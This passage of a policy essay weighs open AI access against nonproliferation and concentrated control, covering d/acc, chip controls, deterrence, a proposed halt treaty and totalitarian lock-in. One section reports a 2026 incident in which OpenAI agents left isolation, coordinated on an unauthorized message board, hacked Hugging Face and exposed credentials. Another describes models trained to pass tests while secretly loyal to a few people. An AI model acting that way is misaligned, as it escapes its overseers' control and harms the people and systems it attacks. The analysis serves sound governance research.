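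Their objection to nonproliferation, the policy of denying dangerous capabilities to most actors, is partly practical. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and states can easily afford training. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so an authority that starts by watching a few data centres has to watch more and more places to achieve the same result.

They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread through huge numbers of computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of applications relied on a few licensed models, one flaw could expose them all. A society that relied on keeping model weights secret might also neglect its other defences, and a single theft could then leave it exposed.

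Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. This argument counts against requiring a licence to train models, but not against paying for better defences. It would be much weaker if the danger became obvious, although by then a dangerous model might already be public.

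They acknowledge that openness could be a mistake. Open releases and more competition would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone built one. They therefore prioritize policies that help either way, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They recommend pursuing open releases "cautiously" and being ready to change course, although a government that does so can only prevent future releases, not undo past ones.

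### Speeding up defence

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, updates a programme he first proposed in 2023. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that protective technologies should arrive before dangerous ones, an aim Buterin shares with Bostrom. Buterin adds the condition that the protection must not depend on giving more power to a central authority.

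Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. Communities can protect themselves and remain free where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by the strongest. Decentralizing AI without improving defences would therefore allow somebody to offer protection and stay in power permanently. Centralizing the defences is also dangerous, because the centre can be the source of the problem. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 is airborne.

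His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has helped stop two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, laboratories publish its sequence, and a software update lets pocket air testers recognize it within a day. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment follow within weeks. Good ventilation and filters already remove much of the virus from indoor air, so people need to do little. About 60% put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak disappears in two months.

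A rough calculation shows how much the filters must reduce transmission. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If 60% of people comply and infect nobody, the other 40% cause all the new infections, so the average falls to 0.4 times its earlier value, which is below one only if it started below 2.5. For a virus that would otherwise spread to five people, filters and ventilation would have to cut transmission by more than half before anyone's tester detected it. The scenario therefore depends on governments or building owners having paid for cleaner air years earlier.

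Another of Buterin's examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A person could prove they hold a valid passport from a certain country without revealing which citizen they are. In the pandemic story, thousands of people share readings from their air testers. Zero-knowledge proofs, together with random noise that hides individual records, reduce the risk that the system leaks who was in which room. If this works, public health officials can have an early warning system without a record of everyone's movements.

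Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from people who expected AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that air filters and secure software would come too late. In reply, he supports liability for AI harms, possibly extending to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment.

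If that were not enough, Buterin would accept a mechanism that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so no one could exempt their own military. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices. Buterin calls such measures stopgaps because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

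This emergency switch is far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon because it involves no surveillance. It is still a lot of central power for a decentralist to accept, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, a newsletter about the original essay, places d/acc between unrestrained development and absolute government control, and the switch brings Buterin even closer to the narrow path.

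### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responds to the view that AI will soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new diseases, so governments must keep it out of their hands. She proposes a strategy she considers more realistic and less authoritarian, built on "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents this as time that society needs to build resilience.

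This makes the big developers' lead useful to everyone else, but it also limits the case for openness. If the first company to reach a dangerous capability published its weights the same day, defenders would have no buffer. Toner's strategy therefore fits best with delayed openness, in which defenders get the new model first and the public gets an equivalent one later. Howard's objection to unequal access still applies during the delay, but it is weaker if the delay is short and many independent defenders have access.

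*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a framework for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Nonproliferation, by contrast, tries to limit the spread itself. A society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against the ones that occur, and remedying the damage when a defence fails. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which become less feasible as more developers appear and which also block beneficial uses.

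### Patching software before attackers have an equal model

Suppose a company finds in January that its new model can discover serious flaws in common software, and expects open models to match it by July. The company delays general release and gives access to the people who maintain operating systems, browsers and network equipment. These maintainers have an advantage over outside attackers because they know the systems and can test them from the inside. They run the model alongside fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs until something breaks. Google has already added language models to its fuzzing of open-source software.

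By April the maintainers have found many of the flaws and written repairs. In May they release updates, and by July hospitals, schools and power companies need to have installed them. An attacker who then downloads an equally good model and runs it on the updated software will often find flaws that the maintainers have already repaired.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software has 100 flaws that such a model could find. If maintainers repair 90 and 80% of computers install the updates, the average computer still has 100 − (90 × 0.8) = 28 flaws. Repairing 99 flaws instead of 90 would lower this to about 21, but getting the original updates onto 95% of computers would lower it to 14.5. The slow work of installing updates can therefore matter more than finding more flaws. These are averages, and a hospital that installed none of the updates still has all 100 flaws. It may be in more danger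 than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maintainers repaired.

In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, patching software is a defense. Police help avoid attacks by catching criminal groups early. Backups and paper procedures are remedies because they let a hospital keep treating patients while its computers are down.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers, which anyone could download, have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. Defenders had the same tools and knew their own systems better, so the tools made software safer in the end. The transition was still painful, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison may be too reassuring, because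 a fuzzer mostly finds ways to make a program fail. Turning a failure into a working attack used to take a skilled person, and AI could supply some of that skill.

Their essay also explains why governments neglect resilience. Resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have made the US federal government bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies may take only an order from the executive branch, and it is more satisfying because it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking. That goal is sensible, but nobody knows whether a government could achieve it within one adaptation buffer.

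### Openness in the politics of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the American government had already restricted exports of advanced chips and was rumoured to be considering voluntary testing before release and even licences for AI companies. They consider export controls a modest measure and think testing could give defenders useful time. But they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, the state would have to restrict open weights and perhaps even access to closed models through a developer's servers. They ask supporters of stronger controls to state in advance where they would stop.

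Advocates of openness also recall earlier attempts to control dangerous knowledge. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, before courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions. Encryption later made online banking possible. The precedent supports scepticism about early bans, but encryption mainly protects its users, and some AI capabilities may be less benign.

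Howard still objects mainly to unequal access. He does not want to slow AI self-improvement, but in a 2026 statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, he suggested how someone who did could go about it. They could bar the laboratory with the best model from using it for frontier AI research, and give everyone else access. The frontier would then stop advancing while the others caught up. Howard accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its own top model for such research while obstructing others. His proposal would be hard to enforce, since outsiders would have to know what a company's researchers were doing with their own model.

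### When attack is much cheaper than defence

The hardest objection is that defenders cannot keep up if an attack costs almost nothing. One person might make a pathogen for the price of a car, while defending against it would require new filters in millions of buildings. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, and can choose the place and time.

Defence can be affordable even when it costs far more than attack, because defenders have far more money. A $100 billion defence costs a million times as much as a $100,000 attack, but it would have taken only about 0.1% of the world's output in 2019. The same defence can also work against many attacks. Clean indoor air reduces the spread of any airborne disease, including ordinary ones, so the spending is useful even if there is never a terrorist attack. At the price Bostrom gives, his surveillance system would have cost roughly $1 trillion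 a year, and a supporter of resilience can fairly ask how much safety the same sum would buy if spent on filters, vaccines and secure software.

Wealth helps only if a defence exists and is ready in time. No amount of spending on air filters would protect a city from a homemade nuclear bomb. When no defence is ready, advocates of openness rely on guarding the physical steps of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor support screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also restrict access and monitor people, so their supporters accept more of premise 3 than their rhetoric suggests. They preserve more liberty because they apply to a small number of laboratories and suppliers instead of everyone who uses a computer, but they work only if the attacker needs something scarce. Advocates of openness could answer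 the threat of something like Bostrom's easy nukes only by saying that nobody has yet found such a weapon.

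## The case for keeping dangerous AI in few hands

Supporters of nonproliferation think dangerous AI is more like real nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials, than like Bostrom's easy nukes. Governments can guard reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles and leave nearly everyone else alone. If AI can be guarded in the same way, premise 4 of the dilemma is false.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies this idea to the present AI industry. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium while companies go on developing AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, propose a much stricter policy. They want an international halt before anyone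 builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

People can copy algorithms and data or carry them in their heads, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and install. Compute also strongly affects what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks, and conclude that a group without many chips can make only limited progress. This argument is more convincing for training a frontier model than for running one, which is why Bremmer and Suleyman expected little from chip controls once a model was trained.

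So few firms control several steps in the chip supply chain that a government can slow everyone else by supervising them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list the main choke points in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms dominate production of the special memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but the MIRI researchers still think it would be hard to copy the whole industry in secret.

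In reply to people who would rather rely on resilience, Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but they deny that this is true of engineered diseases or attacks on infrastructure. A waterworks, unlike a web browser, may run the same software for decades because the plant cannot stop or the supplier has gone out of business. If so, giving defenders a new model first works worst in some of the places where a failure would do the most harm. Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and they don't expect it to last forever. Toner hopes to do something similar with adaptation buffers.

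### Chips, weights and know-how

Hendrycks and colleagues would control chips by extending existing export licences. Sellers would tell the government which chips they were selling, to whom, and where the chips might go next. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would record between visits. If a firm in Singapore bought chips legally and secretly sent them on to China, the inspectors would find them missing. Officials would also confirm that old chips had been destroyed, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

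Features built into the chips could help limit smuggling. A chip can estimate its location by exchanging signals with several known landmarks and measuring the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the landmark. That is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, and a chip in the wrong country could shut down. Chips could also require regular cryptographic permission to keep running, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some smugglers to defeat these measures, but the aim is to leave smugglers with fewer working chips.

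Model weights need a different kind of protection, because one stolen copy can become thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to vet their staff, give as few people as possible access to the weights, and receive warnings from intelligence agencies about hackers' methods. They want security good enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, but they don't think it could stop the best government spies without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, which would also give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely to use it to make a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, but would allow open weights for models without such dangerous abilities.

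Dangerous know-how includes the research ideas behind a model and the weapons instructions it could give users. Companies would guard the research ideas along with the model's weights. Developers would withhold the instructions by training models to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and adding mechanisms that interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. The government would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if its model helped someone cause mass harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licences because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

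Several imperfect controls can work well together. Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls, weight security and safeguards on the model each stop 90% of attackers. If the three are independent, only one attacker in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past them all. But they aren't fully independent, because an attacker who steals the weights has defeated weight security and can also run the model without the company's filters or identity checks.

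The safeguards also weaken the claim that most people need not be watched. Chip controls affect the few organizations that buy data-centre hardware, but companies that look for misuse have to monitor everyone who uses their models. This monitoring is much milder than Bostrom's freedom tags. A company can close an account but cannot arrest anyone, and customers can switch to a less capable open model. Still, if people discuss their health, work and politics with AI, records of their conversations could be very useful to a government looking for its critics.

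### Deterrence between the holders

These controls are aimed at terrorists and small rogue states. They do not stop the major powers from racing each other. To prevent that race, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

If one state is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project. The state could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate the others. Rivals might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training data, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply, and in the extreme case fire missiles at the data centre. A state that expects this has little reason to start. Burying the data centre would help only a little, because construction could take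 three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning against two other plans, a voluntary moratorium and an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They think a moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. A Manhattan Project would be visible from space, and China would probably not wait for it to succeed.

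Deterrence and nonproliferation support each other. A threat of sabotage can restrain a government that has data centres to lose, but it may not restrain an extremist group, so such groups must not get large numbers of chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a project also has to be secure enough to keep terrorists out, yet open enough to espionage that rival states can see its progress and interfere. This may be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but it would be much harder if a few hundred were enough.

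The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because sabotage can go unnoticed. Everyone would notice a nuclear strike, but training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful for hiding sabotage. Hiding it reduces the risk of retaliation, but a government that blames a software bug for its failed training run hasn't learned that its rival is willing to attack, and it may try again.

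### An international halt

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and later use it. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" roughly continues the present system, and "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM. The table gives their ratings of the main risks. "Bad lock-in" includes a permanent authoritarian regime.

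| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who already favour a halt. The raters give three of the four scenarios the same low rating for misuse, so terrorism is not their main reason for preferring a halt to MAIM. They prefer it because they think developers are likely to lose control of superintelligent AI and that mutual threats of sabotage could lead to war. They do not rate the risk of lock-in as lower under a halt than under the present system.

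Scher and colleagues have drafted the agreement that such a halt would need. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the MIRI draft is much more detailed. Its main limits are:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to modify an existing one.
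- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered and monitored facility.

Developers have already trained models above the cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, and researchers could still build specialized systems for purposes like medical diagnosis. The halt might last for decades.

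The limit on clusters makes the cap on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. To match DeepSeek-V3 in three months, a secret project would need roughly 380 H100s, costing about $12 million. Scher and colleagues think states could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. A project three times over the cap could therefore be small enough to escape a search for large data centres. To find it, the authorities would need sales records, interviews with technicians, or a whistleblower. The agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

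The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters just as fast. The limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft would therefore ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips.

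The draft protects the privacy of most people partly by restricting the freedom of a small group. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Researchers could not publish or teach forbidden results. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Even the larger figure is less than one in 100,000 of the world's population, whereas Bostrom's freedom tags would cover everyone. The monitored group would grow if governments also had to monitor people in chip design and manufacturing, which employs about a million people.

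### Who holds power afterwards

Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the most dangerous AI with several "responsible states" and the companies in them. They oppose both a single dominant project and nationalizing AI companies. To share power within a country, they suggest giving each citizen a cryptographic key to a portion of the nation's compute, which only that person could activate or rent out. Citizens could then withhold their compute, much as workers can now withhold their labour.

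Under the MIRI draft, nobody would have superintelligence, but the United States and China would have great authority over everyone else's AI. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. Each could veto decisions by the technical body running the agreement. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips, and members could use sanctions or, if necessary, more drastic measures against a state that tried to build superintelligence. Because the council would act only by consensus, either country could also stop the rules from being relaxed long after the danger had passed.

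Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. A private company might build a superintelligence that obeys the company, and between one and ten people could then control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is far away, or that no small group could control it, has much less reason to accept a council of two superpowers.

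Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that several holders would keep one another in check, but this applies mainly to relations between states. China might sabotage an American project that threatened China, but it would be unlikely to attack a data centre because the American government was using it to spy on Americans. Citizens' compute keys might help, but if chips need regular permission to run, whoever grants it could switch off the citizens' share as well. Protection against a domestic seizure of power would have to come from courts, legislatures and other institutions outside the nonproliferation regime.

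### When the holders' own systems do the harm

Keeping AI in few hands also does not by itself make it safe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems and had meant to keep them isolated. The hack lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

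OpenAI's technical report called the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone at OpenAI realized it. The agents also obtained secret credentials and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. This matters for nonproliferation because security programmes mostly guard against hackers and disloyal employees, but a developer's own agents could also leak secrets.

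Other companies had such problems too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026, METR had used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Most were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they make it hard to treat that attack as one company's bad luck.

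Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that wider access would have made matters worse. OpenAI could stop its agents, slow its research and improve its monitoring. If the weights had been public, anybody could have run a similar group of agents, and no company could have shut them all down. I think this is right, but it shows only that closed models are safer than open ones.

The incident is stronger evidence against the idea that a few firms are easy to supervise. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to the week of the attack and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have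 detected any. A regulator with a legal right of entry could demand more time and more records, and METR has called for independent investigators to have broad access. But a firm with a few thousand employees may run many more agents than that, and a regulator would have to understand what all those agents were doing.

MIRI's researchers could take the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason to limit what companies build, since guarding it well may be impossible. The attack also makes their own plan harder. Their draft mainly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think those models were obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive monitoring. The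 attack was far from a catastrophe, but the agents needed no further training to carry it out.

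## The case that concentrated control is the greater danger

Chip permits, inspections and vetted access all give somebody power over other people's use of AI. People who consider concentrated control the greater danger ask how anyone would take that power back if its holders abused it. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this question in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), his chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited.

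Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. If he is right, a regime might keep killing even if nothing threatened its hold on power.

### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

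Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan asked in a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. If it was luck, a future dictator could learn from the mistakes of these regimes.

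Caplan thinks the survival of these regimes depends mainly on succession. The founders were ruthless, and a regime can last as long as each new leader is ruthless too. According to a reader's summary of Caplan's view in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Stalin's successors gradually lost their nerve, ending with Mikhail Gorbachev. They lost it partly because they could see how much richer the West was. A totalitarian state with free rivals has to expose its future leaders to such influences, or it falls dangerously far behind. The comparison with the West matters most when future leaders make it. In the same series, Caplan doubts that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system, and he attributes Stalin's arrests of people with foreign contacts to paranoia.

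Surveillance could counter the loss of belief. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would record officials as well as citizens, so a regime could spot the next Gorbachev while still a junior official and end his career. World government would remove the outside comparison, since there would be no richer neighbour to envy or keep up with, and no foreign army to fear. People also could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it.

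Succession is a harder problem, but 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how AI might solve it. A dictator could give an AI system control of the army and the surveillance network, and instruct it to pursue his goals after his death. Error correction and multiple copies would keep the system from changing as its hardware wore out. This requires an AI that follows its instructions for centuries, and nobody knows how to build one. A dictator who tried and failed might lose control to the AI.

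Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relies on rival states to prevent this outcome. The 25% figure includes cases where a totalitarian state conquers every other country, so it is not an estimate of the risk from founding a democratic world government.

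He worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would be used to justify world government, so that people trying to prevent one catastrophe would cause another. But he also wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over this.

### Taking power without accomplices

Caplan was mainly concerned with how a dictatorship lasts, while *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could establish one. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. When Soviet hardliners moved against Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers and officials would make their consent unnecessary.

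A head of state might concentrate power openly, by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Every replacement would remove someone who could have refused an illegal order. The systems would work as intended, so making AI more obedient would not help unless developers also limited whom it obeys and what it will do.

Hidden loyalties would allow a coup by someone with no public authority. A company executive or a few engineers could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving them. The army might then buy the model and connect it to weapons. If the company also used that model to build the next one, the new model could inherit the loyalty, and replacing the old one would then not remove the problem.

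A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could be dangerous even if the AI had no secret loyalty to them. If their AI were far better than anyone else's, they could run huge numbers of copies to plan, hack and design weapons, while everyone outside the project underestimated what the group could do. Nonproliferation would make this easier by limiting who else has advanced AI.

These routes depend on AI and robots that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which no government has yet. One reader of the paper pointed out on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the job and could not easily use people to keep it under control. An AI with its own goals could then take power for itself. So people who fear losing control of AI also have a reason to prevent human coups.

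### Rulers who no longer need workers

Even a government that came to power legally could lose its reasons to look after people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this danger to the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil. Most governments depend on taxing people's work, so they benefit when citizens are educated and employed. A government with enough oil money can neglect its citizens and still pay its army. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* with readers, Drago and Laine cite Karl's 1997 research on how the economies of oil exporters shape their institutions.

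If AI did most of the work, companies would have little reason to train or pay people, and governments would lose much of their financial reason to fund schools. Citizens would also lose the power to strike. The AI's owners could then keep their position indefinitely, and everyone else would have no way to rise.

The comparison with oil also gives some grounds for hope. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but very little say in government. An AI-rich state might also keep its people comfortable, though their comfort would depend on the goodwill of its rulers.

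The intelligence curse is also an imperfect argument for openness, because a hundred competing companies could replace workers just as quickly as one. Wider access would help only if ordinary people could use it to earn a living or gain some bargaining power. Drago and Laine therefore want developers to build technology that keeps people economically relevant, as well as technical defences against AI catastrophes.

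### Weighing lock-in against disaster

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because humanity could not recover from either. People who fear concentrated control most add that humanity has recovered from terrible disasters. The overview puts the Black Death's toll at 200 million, which it equates with four billion deaths today, yet the societies the plague struck eventually rebuilt. "Recoverable" here applies only to civilization as a whole, not to the people who died.

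An example with mostly invented numbers shows how a small chance of lock-in can outweigh a much larger chance of disaster. Suppose open access brings a 10% chance this century of a disaster that sets civilization back 100 years, and strict central control cuts this to 2% but adds a 0.3% chance of a tyranny that lasts 10,000 years.

The 0.3% is 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century. It is the product of a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries, and a 5% chance that they succeed. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three numbers, and it set the last one low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

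The expected loss is 10% × 100 = 10 years under open access and (2% × 100) + (0.3% × 10,000) = 32 years under central control. The loss under central control is more than three times as large, even though a disaster under open access is over thirty times as likely as the tyranny.

The result depends on how long the tyranny lasts. If it lasted 1,000 years, the expected loss under central control would be only 5 years, and control would be the better choice. The two options are equally bad at about 2,700 years. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century, so the argument assumes that AI would make such regimes last far longer than any has so far.

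The example leaves out extinction, which is also irreversible. If extinction counts as the same 10,000-year loss as the tyranny, central control becomes the better choice once more than about 2.8% of disasters, or one in 36, end in extinction. Assuming a much longer future hardly helps the case against control, because it makes both extinction and tyranny worse. The threshold never rises above 3.75% however long the future is. That limit is the 0.3% chance of tyranny that control adds, divided by the 8% chance of disaster that it removes.

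Someone who mainly expects fraud, hacking and local terrorism can reasonably think that almost no disasters would end in extinction, while someone who expects engineered pandemics or uncontrollable AI may think that many would. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, given how widely people are scattered. Anyone who argues that people would be permanently disempowered likewise has to show that they would lose every realistic way to regain their influence. Advocates on both sides of this dispute often skip these explanations.

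### Tyranny after a disaster

Suleyman and Bhaskar think a disaster could lead to tyranny, which the comparison so far has treated as a separate outcome. Frightened people would demand the surveillance they had previously rejected. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people. An engineered disease that killed millions would presumably create much stronger pressure for surveillance.

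Preventing disasters would also prevent any tyranny they would have led to. In the example, central control removes an 8% chance of disaster. If 3.75% of those disasters, about one in 27, would have led to a lasting tyranny, control would prevent as much tyranny as it caused. That threshold is not high, which is probably the most serious difficulty for people who would rather risk disaster than concentrate power.

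They can answer that a disaster would probably lead many countries to build separate surveillance states. Unless every country did so, the worst of these states would still have freer neighbours, and Caplan's estimates suggest that this makes permanent tyranny much less likely. A global authority created in advance would remove that protection. But a disaster bad enough to frighten every country might also lead them to create such an authority in a hurry.

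Caplan's advice is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He observes that many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century became rich through gradual growth, while others that declared total war on it starved their people. The lesson applies better to slow problems than to a disease that could spread around the world before anyone could reconsider. This camp has a stronger case on sudden dangers if it also supports decentralized defences like Buterin's.

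### One AI project or several

The same trade-off arises in plans to merge Western work on AGI into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, considers how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. Forethought finds that only the concentration of power would be clearly worse with one project, though it is unsure by how much.

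A merger would stop Western companies from racing each other. But regulation could also slow them, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining all Western compute might give the United States a larger lead, and with it more time to pause when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down.

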